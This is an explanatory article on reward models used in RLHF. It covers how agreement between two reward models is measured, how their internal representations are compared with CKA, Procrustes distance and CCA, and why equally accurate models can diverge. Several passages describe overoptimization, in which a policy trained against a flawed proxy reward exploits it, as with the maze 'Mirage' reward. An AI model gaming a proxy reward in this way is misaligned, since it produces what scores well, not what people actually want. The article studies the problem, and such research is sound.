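# Behavioral agreement and internal similarity between reward models

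## What does it mean for two reward models to agree?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still follows the loop that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) laid out for summaries of Reddit posts. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

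Suppose a developer has trained two reward models, and in 70% of test cases each gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. The developer must pick one to train against, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. But the two may score responses on different features. One might depend mostly on whether a response answers the question, and the other on length and tone, which correlate with good answers in the test data. In that case the choice could matter a good deal, because training will produce more of whatever the chosen model rewards.

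### From language model to reward model

Most reward models start out as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state, and an output layer turns the last of these vectors into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that output layer off and put a reward head in its place. The usual head, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a linear map from the hidden state at the final token to a single score. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) puts this in one line:

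r(x, y) = φᵀ e(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, e(x, y) the last hidden state and φ the weights of the head. The hidden state often has thousands of entries and the score is one number, so very different hidden states can give the same score.

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs from a single prompt. The standard way to turn such labels into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

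P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the whole network, including the head, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other). If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so raising every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change it.

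### What optimization does to the responses

Once trained, the reward model serves to improve a policy, which is the name for the language model under optimization. The simpler method is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Its usual objective, here in the form that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give it, is to maximize

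average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy at the start. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's output distribution has moved from the old one: it is the average, over responses that the new policy writes, of the log of their new probability divided by their old one. A large λ keeps the policy close to where it began. According to Lambert, this penalty was still the most popular safeguard in 2026.

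Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both produce responses unlike those in the test set. In best-of-n, each candidate is an ordinary sample from an unchanged model, but the selected response is the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward model overrates some feature, the candidate with most of that feature has an advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound on the resulting KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reinforcement learning typically goes much further and can arrive at responses that the initial policy would almost never have written. Even before optimization starts, the policy's responses differ from those in the preference data, which generally came from some other model, and the KL penalty does not correct this mismatch.

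Training raises a proxy reward, a learned score that stands in for what people want. To study overoptimization, researchers also need a gold reward, which they treat as the truth for the duration of an experiment and often take from a larger reward model. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees what looks like steady progress.

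### Two models with 70% accuracy

Behavioral agreement is how often two reward models put the same responses in the same order, whether or not that order is right. It differs from held-out accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, which is the share of unseen preference pairs on which the model scores the preferred response higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally defines accuracy, counting a tie as half a success. Agreement needs no preference labels, so one can measure it on any responses, including those of an optimized policy.

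An accuracy of 70% is realistic. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% from other labelers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 mid-sized reward models on preferences between summaries, varying only the random seed. The models' accuracy averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

Two equally accurate models that each get 300 of 1,000 pairs wrong can agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of the pairs. If they fail on the same 300 pairs, they agree on all 1,000. If they never fail on the same pair, they disagree on the 600 pairs where one of them fails and agree on the other 400. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%.

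That middle figure is the one to compare against. An agreement of 58% sounds like a modest kinship between the two models, when it is exactly what two unrelated models with this accuracy would show. At 90% accuracy, unrelated models agree on 82% of pairs. Raw agreement thus rises with accuracy even where the models have nothing in common, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction for this when they compared image classifiers with people. They applied Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between raters, to the question of whether both systems are right or both wrong on the same items:

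κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Zero means agreement at the level of chance, given the two accuracies, and 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same items. For the two reward models the possibilities look like this:

| How the errors fall (1,000 pairs) | Both right | Both wrong | Same order | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 400 | 0 | 40% | −0.43 |
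| Independent errors | 490 | 90 | 58% | 0 |
| Half of the answers copied | 595 | 195 | 79% | 0.5 |
| Identical errors | 700 | 300 | 100% | 1 |

The row about copying uses a result from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025). If one model copies the other's answer with some probability, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy, κ equals the probability of copying. This is a helpful way to interpret κ, though it doesn't imply that reward models literally copy each other.

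Kappa is hard to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. A 70% model and a 90% model can't exceed a κ of about 0.41, even if the weaker model makes every mistake the stronger one makes. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, so a few hundred pairs are too few to distinguish 0.45 from 0.55. The value also depends on whether one computes it from errors or from raw choices (left or right response, in random order). With raw choices, expected agreement is always 50%, and two unrelated 70% models have a κ of 0.16 rather than zero.

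Bad labels are a less obvious trap, and I think the literature on judges shows why it deserves attention.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured accuracy and shared errors on the same preference pairs. It used LLM judges, which are language models that read two responses and name the better one, with no reward head. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, five open-weight judges averaged 66% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.20, while three frontier judges from different companies averaged 92% with a correlation of 0.56. (For equally accurate models, this correlation equals κ.) The more accurate judges had more correlated errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found among language models answering multiple-choice questions.

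Shared blind spots would explain the result, but wrong labels might too, because two judges who are both right about a mislabeled pair are both counted as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels for ten weaker judges, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Wrong labels affect accurate judges far more. If 5% of the labels were wrong, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent mistakes would show a correlation of about 0.56 from the wrong labels alone. This calculation is not evidence that RewardBench has that error rate, but it shows why a high κ between two accurate models is hard to interpret without examining the pairs.

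### More than two responses

A preference pair contains two responses, while best-of-n may choose among 16 or 64. Rank correlation extends the comparison to these longer lists. Kendall's tau is the share of all possible pairs in a list that two models order alike minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the models order 75% of pairs the same way. Spearman's correlation, which Eisenstein and colleagues computed over five responses per prompt, compares positions in the two rankings and gives more weight to large differences in position. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses reward models to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, which gives 4,950 pairs per prompt, compared with one in a typical test set.

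Longer lists can reveal disagreement that a leaderboard doesn't show. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten high-ranking reward models from RewardBench score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tau between models averaged 0.55, which means that two models ordered about 78% of token pairs the same way, on average. The researchers conclude that reward models are not interchangeable. This evidence is at best suggestive for the developer's problem, because the ten models differ in size, base model and training, and one-token answers are very different from normal responses.

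Two reward models can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the top-ranked response, which is the one best-of-n selects. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and two models can agree on 119 of them but choose different winners if they disagree only about the order of the top two. They can also choose the same winner but rank the other fifteen responses in opposite orders, in which case they agree on just 15 pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, therefore reports best-of-N accuracy alongside pairwise accuracy, and a model passes a best-of-N item only if it ranks the preferred response above all the alternatives. The analogous measure of agreement is how often two models choose the same winner.

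Two reward models that rank every response identically can still produce different policies in reinforcement learning. They will make the same best-of-n choices from the same samples, but the KL-penalized objective also depends on the size of the score differences. Doubling all of a model's scores changes no rankings, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, the weight on the KL penalty.

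### Same output, different computation

All of these measures describe a reward model's outputs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. Goel and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that shared mistakes can serve as a proxy for shared mechanisms, on the grounds that similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. However, while low agreement is good evidence that two models compute their scores differently, high agreement on a test set doesn't settle whether they compute them the same way.

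Two sorting algorithms can work differently inside but return the same output for every possible input, so the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants the sorted list. Reward models are known to match, at best, on the inputs that someone has tried, and optimizing a policy against them can produce others. Researchers can look for differences that the scores don't reveal by comparing the two networks' hidden states, using measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). When does agreement between reward models hide an internal difference, and does that difference predict anything, especially whether policies trained against the two models will diverge? No published study appears to have tested this directly by matching reward models for agreement, measuring their internal similarity and then optimizing a policy against each, so the answers have to come from experiments that each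 cover part of it.

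## How is similarity inside two models measured?

To compare two networks internally, a researcher runs the same N inputs through both. For reward models, each input is a prompt with a response. The researcher chooses a layer, records each model's hidden state at that layer for every input, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix, X for one model and Y for the other. Corresponding rows of X and Y come from the same input.

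The columns have no such pairing. Each column holds the values of one neuron (one entry of the hidden state) across all the responses, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A reward head allows even more freedom, because rotating every last hidden state and φ in the same way leaves all the scores φᵀe unchanged.

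Models that started from the same pretrained network are a partial exception, because they inherit its neurons. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after further training. Individual neurons largely kept their roles through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, unless the training was very long. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, changed those roles.

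A measure of internal similarity should therefore give the same value however the neurons are arranged. A measure is called invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its value. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures, which are invariant to different changes.

A small invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Take two reward models of width 2 and eight responses, one for each combination of topic (cooking or law), correctness (right or wrong) and length (long or short). In both models, the first entry of the hidden state is +10 for cooking and −10 for law. The second entry is +1 or −1 and encodes correctness in model A and length in model B. Each head uses only the second entry, so A's scores depend only on correctness and B's only on length. The two sets of scores have a correlation of zero across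 the eight responses.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, and it has since become one of the most common choices. The linear version, after subtracting each column's mean, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives an N × N table of how alike the model's hidden states are for each pair of responses. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. A value of 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale.

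For the two small models, CKA is 800² / (800² + 8²), or 0.9999, although their scores are unrelated. Both models encode topic in the same way, and topic accounts for 99% of the variance in each. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA weights each direction in the hidden states by the variance it explains, so a direction with little variance has little effect on CKA, even if the reward head uses only that direction.

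Procrustes distance starts from the question of how well one set of hidden states can fit onto the other by rotation:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

The squared Procrustes distance between X and Y equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If both matrices are first centered and scaled to norm 1, the squared distance runs from 0 (a perfect fit) to 2. The small models are 0.02 apart. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance is a metric, so two models that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

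Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is older and more permissive. It finds a weighted sum of one model's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the responses. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. The usual summary is the mean of the correlations. In the example, the correlations are 1 (topic) and 0 (correctness against length), so the mean is 0.5. CCA gives the most sensible result of the three here because it counts all directions equally, regardless of their variance.

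| Measure | Identical models | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | The two small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | no effect | no effect | changes the value | 0.9999 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, after centering and scaling | 0 | no effect | no effect | changes the value | 0.02 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | no effect | no effect | no effect | 0.5 |

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should be invariant to every invertible linear map. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer could undo any such map, so the map makes no difference to what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to such maps, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions have large variance, so the scale of a direction carries information. They also prove that a measure with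 this invariance gives the same value for every pair of full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. CCA has this invariance, so it is useless for comparing reward models of width 4,096 on 2,000 responses. A common remedy is to discard the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, but in a reward model these may include the direction the reward head uses to compute the score.

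Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. The best match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA and 1.4% of the time with mean CCA. This result contributed a lot to CKA's popularity, though the gap was specific to convolutional networks. On Transformers, the architecture behind language models and reward models, all the measures they tried matched layers reasonably well, including a version of CCA.

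Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and model stitching are also often used. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities between inputs for each model, then compares the two tables, typically by rank correlation. Its invariances depend on how the researcher defines similarity within and between the tables. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, usually through a small trained layer, and tests how well the hybrid performs. *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) points out that stitching measures compatibility rather than similarity. If a stitched reward model keeps its held-out accuracy, the later layers can use what the early layers supply, but the two networks' hidden states may still be quite different.

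All of these methods measure how much two models differ. Identifying what differs requires other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into more interpretable features.

### Which hidden states to compare in a reward model

There appears to be no standard protocol for reward models, but the way they compute a score narrows the options.

The last layer is the natural starting point because the reward head takes it as input. The first few layers are less informative because their hidden states still largely reflect the inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two image networks by adding heavy random noise to the weights of a trained one. At the first layer, CKA was 0.99 between these two scrambled networks but only 0.95 between the original network and a fine-tuned copy. When they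 removed the part of each network's similarity table that could be predicted from the similarity of the raw images, the values fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the original and its fine-tuned copy.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 32-layer models that means 1,024 comparisons, and the highest score will be high partly by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this effect grows with the number of layers, so deeper models look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Two reward models with the same architecture don't need this search, because each layer can be compared with the same-numbered layer in the other model.

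Measured similarity also depends on which tokens' hidden states are compared. The usual reward head reads the hidden state at the final token, whereas many similarity studies average over all tokens. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the prompt's tokens have the same hidden states whatever response follows. If the prompt is 300 tokens long and the response 100, three quarters of the hidden states in the average are identical for good and bad responses.

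A less obvious choice is between single responses and preference pairs. Reward training depends only on score differences within a prompt, and for a linear head

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = φᵀ(e(x, A) − e(x, B))

One can instead compute the difference between the two hidden states for each pair of responses to the same prompt, and run CKA on those differences. Subtracting cancels whatever the two hidden states have in common, including most of what they encode about the prompt. In the small example, the topic stands in for the prompt. Taking the difference for every pair of responses that share a topic removes the topic entry, and CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0. If every difference is the preferred response minus the rejected one, their mean is the average direction of preference, and centering the columns removes it. Including each pair in both orders avoids this, because the mean is then zero.

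In a model of width 4,096, the head computes the score from one direction of the last hidden state, the direction of φ. The 4,095 perpendicular directions have no effect on the score for any input. CKA at the last layer may therefore be low or high because of directions that don't affect the score. Restricting the comparison to the direction of φ reduces each matrix to a single column of scores. Linear CKA then becomes the squared correlation between the two columns, which measures the models' behavior rather than their internal similarity. The differences that matter for optimization are in how the earlier layers compute the score, because these can make the two models' scores diverge on untested responses.

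A compromise is to swap the models' heads, putting A's head on B's hidden states and measuring held-out accuracy. This can be done directly if both reward models come from the same pretrained network. Models with different origins would first need a rotation to line up their neurons, such as the one from the Procrustes fit. Chan and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They fitted a linear readout to one model's hidden states, froze it and applied it to another's. The readout still worked after reinforcement learning but got worse after supervised fine-tuning.

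### Similarity from a shared starting point

Two reward models that start from the same pretrained network have identical hidden states before reward training, so their CKA starts at 1. A high CKA after training may only mean that training changed both models slightly, and doesn't show that they learned the same thing from the preference data.

How much a short way can matter is visible in *PRISM*, a study of language models that had nothing to do with reward models. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, took models of about 8 billion parameters through an extra round of training on math, code and science text, and then through reinforcement learning. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of 200 prompts and computed linear CKA at each layer. Between the models before and after reinforcement learning, it was above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three kinds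 of text. On 200 math problems, meanwhile, the share of correct answers changed considerably:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 61.6% | 83.0% |

In the same setup, CKA was lower between the original models and the versions with extra training. On math prompts, it fell to about 0.63 at Granite's last layer and 0.41 at one of Nemotron-H's later layers. Reinforcement learning changed the models much less than the extra training did. In the two models whose weights Runwal and colleagues examined, it changed only about 5% of the parameters by more than 1%.

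The evidence against relying on CKA here is good but not conclusive. The hidden states came from models reading fixed prompts, while the benchmark had the models write solutions of a thousand tokens or more. Slight changes in each token's probabilities can add up over that length. A reward model reads a response and gives one score, so small differences have less chance to accumulate. Still, a CKA of 0.998 between two reward models with the same origin would be weak evidence that they score responses alike.

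Other measures may pick up what CKA misses. Chan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the overall arrangement of hidden states, as measured by linear CKA, but changed which inputs were each other's nearest neighbors. However, no single measure can be relied on to detect every difference. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues deliberately altered how neurons were organized in networks that recognize handwritten digits, and RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score all stayed statistically the same.

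For reward models, a fairly simple way to reduce the problem is to remove the shared origin from the comparison. Cui and colleagues used regression to remove the similarity of the raw images, and the same method could remove the similarity table of the pretrained network. The remainder would reflect what each model gained from reward training.

### Similarity from shared topics

CKA can also be high because two models sort inputs into the same broad categories. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries in a 2026 competition on comparing networks, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and that agreement about categories dominates when the inputs come from many categories. When vision models were compared on varied images, those with the least capacity had the highest CKA, which the paper attributes to their having little room for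 anything beyond the categories. When all the images were of dogs, so that only the breed varied, differences between architectures appeared.

In the original work on CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that two image classifiers trained to distinguish ten classes shared about ten directions near the output.

For reward models, the categories would be things like topic, language and type of request. Preference datasets mix coding questions with poems and medical advice, and any competent language model separates these. Two reward models could therefore have a high CKA across such a dataset even if they treat the difference between a good poem and a bad one differently, much like the two small models with their topic entry. This is an inference from image classifiers, but one can easily check it by computing CKA among many responses to the same prompt, or on the differences within preference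 pairs, and seeing how far it drops.

Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that similarity on one dataset didn't reliably carry over to another. Pairs of models with middling similarity varied the most across datasets. A developer who wants to know how similar two reward models are under optimization should therefore measure similarity on the responses that optimization produces, such as best-of-n winners, as well as on the preference test set.

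### What a similarity score needs beside it

Even unrelated networks have a CKA above zero. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA expected by chance grows with the ratio of the layer's width to the number of inputs. For independent random numbers with equal variance, the standard formula gives about D / (D + N), where D is the width and N is the number of inputs. With a width of 4,096, that is 0.95 for 200 inputs and 0.09 for 40,000. Real hidden states have most of their variance in far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it has to be measured. The value of 0.41 in *PRISM* shows that the chance level there was far below 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA that removes most of this effect.

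Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each response in X now has the wrong partner, and compute the similarity again. After 200 shuffles they take the value τ that only 5% of the results exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With τ = 0.6, calibration lowers a raw CKA of 0.9 to 0.75. If a study reports the best match over many layers, it has to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. Calibration can change conclusions. Earlier work had reported that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. After calibration, most of that trend disappeared for CKA but persisted for a measure based on nearest neighbors.

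In preference data, responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so two models can beat a baseline made by shuffling responses across the whole dataset just by distinguishing between prompts. Shuffling only among responses to the same prompt is a stricter test, because the models must then also be similar in how they represent the differences between those responses.

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network will be more similar than chance even before reward training, so chance is too low a baseline for them. It is more useful to compare their similarity with that of two reward models that differ only in random seed, and with the similarity of each reward model to the pretrained network.

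A report of internal similarity should state the measure, the layer and token, the inputs and the baselines. For example, with invented numbers, two reward models might have a debiased linear CKA of 0.90 for last-layer hidden states at the final token. The inputs might be 10,000 pairs of responses from the initial policy, with CKA computed on the difference in hidden states within each pair. The baselines might be 0.96 between two seeds of the same model, 0.93 between each model and the pretrained network, and 0.02 after shuffling. These results would show that the two models differ by more than a change of seed would explain, and that they are less similar to each other than either is to the pretrained network.

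## Why can reward models rank alike and differ inside?

Two reward models that order every test pair the same way can still give different scores. One may score every response to a certain prompt 5 points higher, have score gaps twice as large, or score responses outside the test set quite differently. Even when their scores match, their hidden states can differ. The evidence comes from theorems, small simulated environments and worked examples, none of which involve policies trained against pairs of real reward models. It shows that these differences are possible, but not how common they are.

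### What preference data leave open

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how the responses rank. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

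Some reward models score every token instead of the whole response, so their rewards can differ in more ways without changing which responses they prefer. Potential shaping adds to each token's reward the change that the token causes in Φ, where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero for finished responses. Over a whole response, these additions sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to the same prompt. *From r to Q\** (2024) extends the equivalence to rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which induce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

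With unlimited data, noisy comparisons reveal more about the size of score gaps than perfect ones do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap between the two scores must be about 1, and if they prefer A 95% of the time, it must be about 3. If they always prefer A, the data give only the order. The result assumes that many people compare each pair. With a single label per pair, a reward model has to infer the frequencies from similar pairs, and held-out accuracy doesn't test whether it inferred them correctly.

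Even the training loss barely constrains the size of a large reward gap. A gap of 5 corresponds to a preference probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 to 99.995%, so their losses differ by less than 0.007 on a pair where everyone agrees.

The largest gap in the preference data is responses unlike any that people compared. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward function learned in one environment and used in another where an agent can reach very different states. No guarantee is possible there, and the learned rewards mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. They also prove that, when rewards depend on the next state, the learned reward can take any value wherever the same action leads to different next states in the two environments. This second result doesn't carry over to text generation, because adding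 a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. The first does, and it is enough to cause trouble because optimization leads a policy to write responses that the preference data didn't contain.

### Comparing reward functions without the harmless differences

If some differences can't affect a policy, a comparison should remove them before measuring anything. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that cancels any potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of situations, the coverage distribution. The distance is

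D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, 0.71 for none and 1 for opposite rewards. For reward models that score whole responses, the standard form is easy to compute: subtract from each score the model's average score for that prompt.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance D between two reward functions limits regret, which is the reward lost, as measured by the first function, when following the best policy for the second. The limit is proportional to D and to a factor K, which is large if the optimized policies often do things that are rare in the coverage distribution. If they do something absent from that distribution, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no limit.

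They built an example to exploit this weakness. In a simulated maze, a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert almost never goes there, and an agent moving at random rarely does. The last column below gives the true reward that trained policies collected. Values closer to zero are better.

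| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the truth, random movement | Expert movement | Mixture of both | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either learned reward when compared on the expert's movements, but it trains a terrible policy. The mixture revealed this flaw because it happened to include the right part of the maze. Preference pairs written by an ordinary language model may be a similarly narrow sample for a reward model, and it is much harder to know which responses to include when they could be any text.

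There are two notable objections to EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that its standard form requires evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. This matters less for models that score whole responses, because one can average over responses that a policy actually wrote. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small EPIC distance guarantees nothing about the form of regret that matters, which is regret relative to the range between the best and worst policies.

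STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions, computed in three steps. The first step removes shaping and any shift of reward among an action's possible next states that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. The second divides each result by its size to remove overall scale, and the third measures the distance between the two normalized reward functions. A STARC distance gives an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

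Ranking all policies the same way is a much stronger condition than ranking all responses the same way. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 10, and another scores them 0, 9 and 10, so both rank the responses identically. Compare a policy that always writes the middle response with one that writes the best half the time and the worst half the time. The first reward model gives these policies average scores of 1 and 5, and the second gives them 9 and 5. The models rank the policies in opposite orders only because the gaps between their response scores differ.

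In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in a simulated robot-arm task, where the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0. The ranking was still correct, with a reversed reward farthest away at 1.71. A developer who estimated STARC distances between reward models from samples might also get inaccurate values in the correct order.

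Both distances ignore the overall scale of the scores, which does matter in RLHF because of the KL penalty.

### The angle between proxy and true reward

A reward function can also be close to the true one and still produce a bad policy if it is optimized for long enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between two of these directions, measured after removing the parts that can't affect any policy, is a STARC distance.

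A single prompt with three possible responses can show the mechanism. A policy is a point in a triangle, given by its three probabilities. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0, so the angle between them is about 47°. A policy that chooses at random has a true reward of 0.53. Raising the proxy reward as steeply as possible first takes probability away from the third response, which is the worst by both measures, and the true reward rises to 0.75. The third response then has no probability left, and the policy is at the edge of the triangle. It can only raise the proxy reward further by moving along the edge toward the second response, which lowers the true reward to 0.6.

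When the angle is below 90°, a policy that starts in the interior always improves at first on both the proxy and the true reward. Its path then turns each time it reaches a new boundary, and a turn can take it in a direction that lowers the true reward. This is more likely when the angle is large. Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases. They made their proxies by mixing random reward functions, so this percentage is not an estimate for learned reward models.

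They also derive a rule for stopping optimization once the proxy gains too little for the distance the policy moves. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and in RLHF nobody knows that angle. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The angle between two reward models, however, can be estimated. If they are 60° apart, at least one must be 30° or more from the truth. A small angle doesn't show that either model is close to the truth, because both may be wrong in the same direction.

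### Nearly equal outputs from unrelated hidden states

All of this concerns scores. For hidden states, the most relevant theorem is about classifiers and language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀ g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden state and g(y) is a vector for the label. In a language model the labels are the possible next tokens. Earlier work had shown that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one network's hidden states into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether nearly the same probabilities imply nearly such a map, and proved that they don't.

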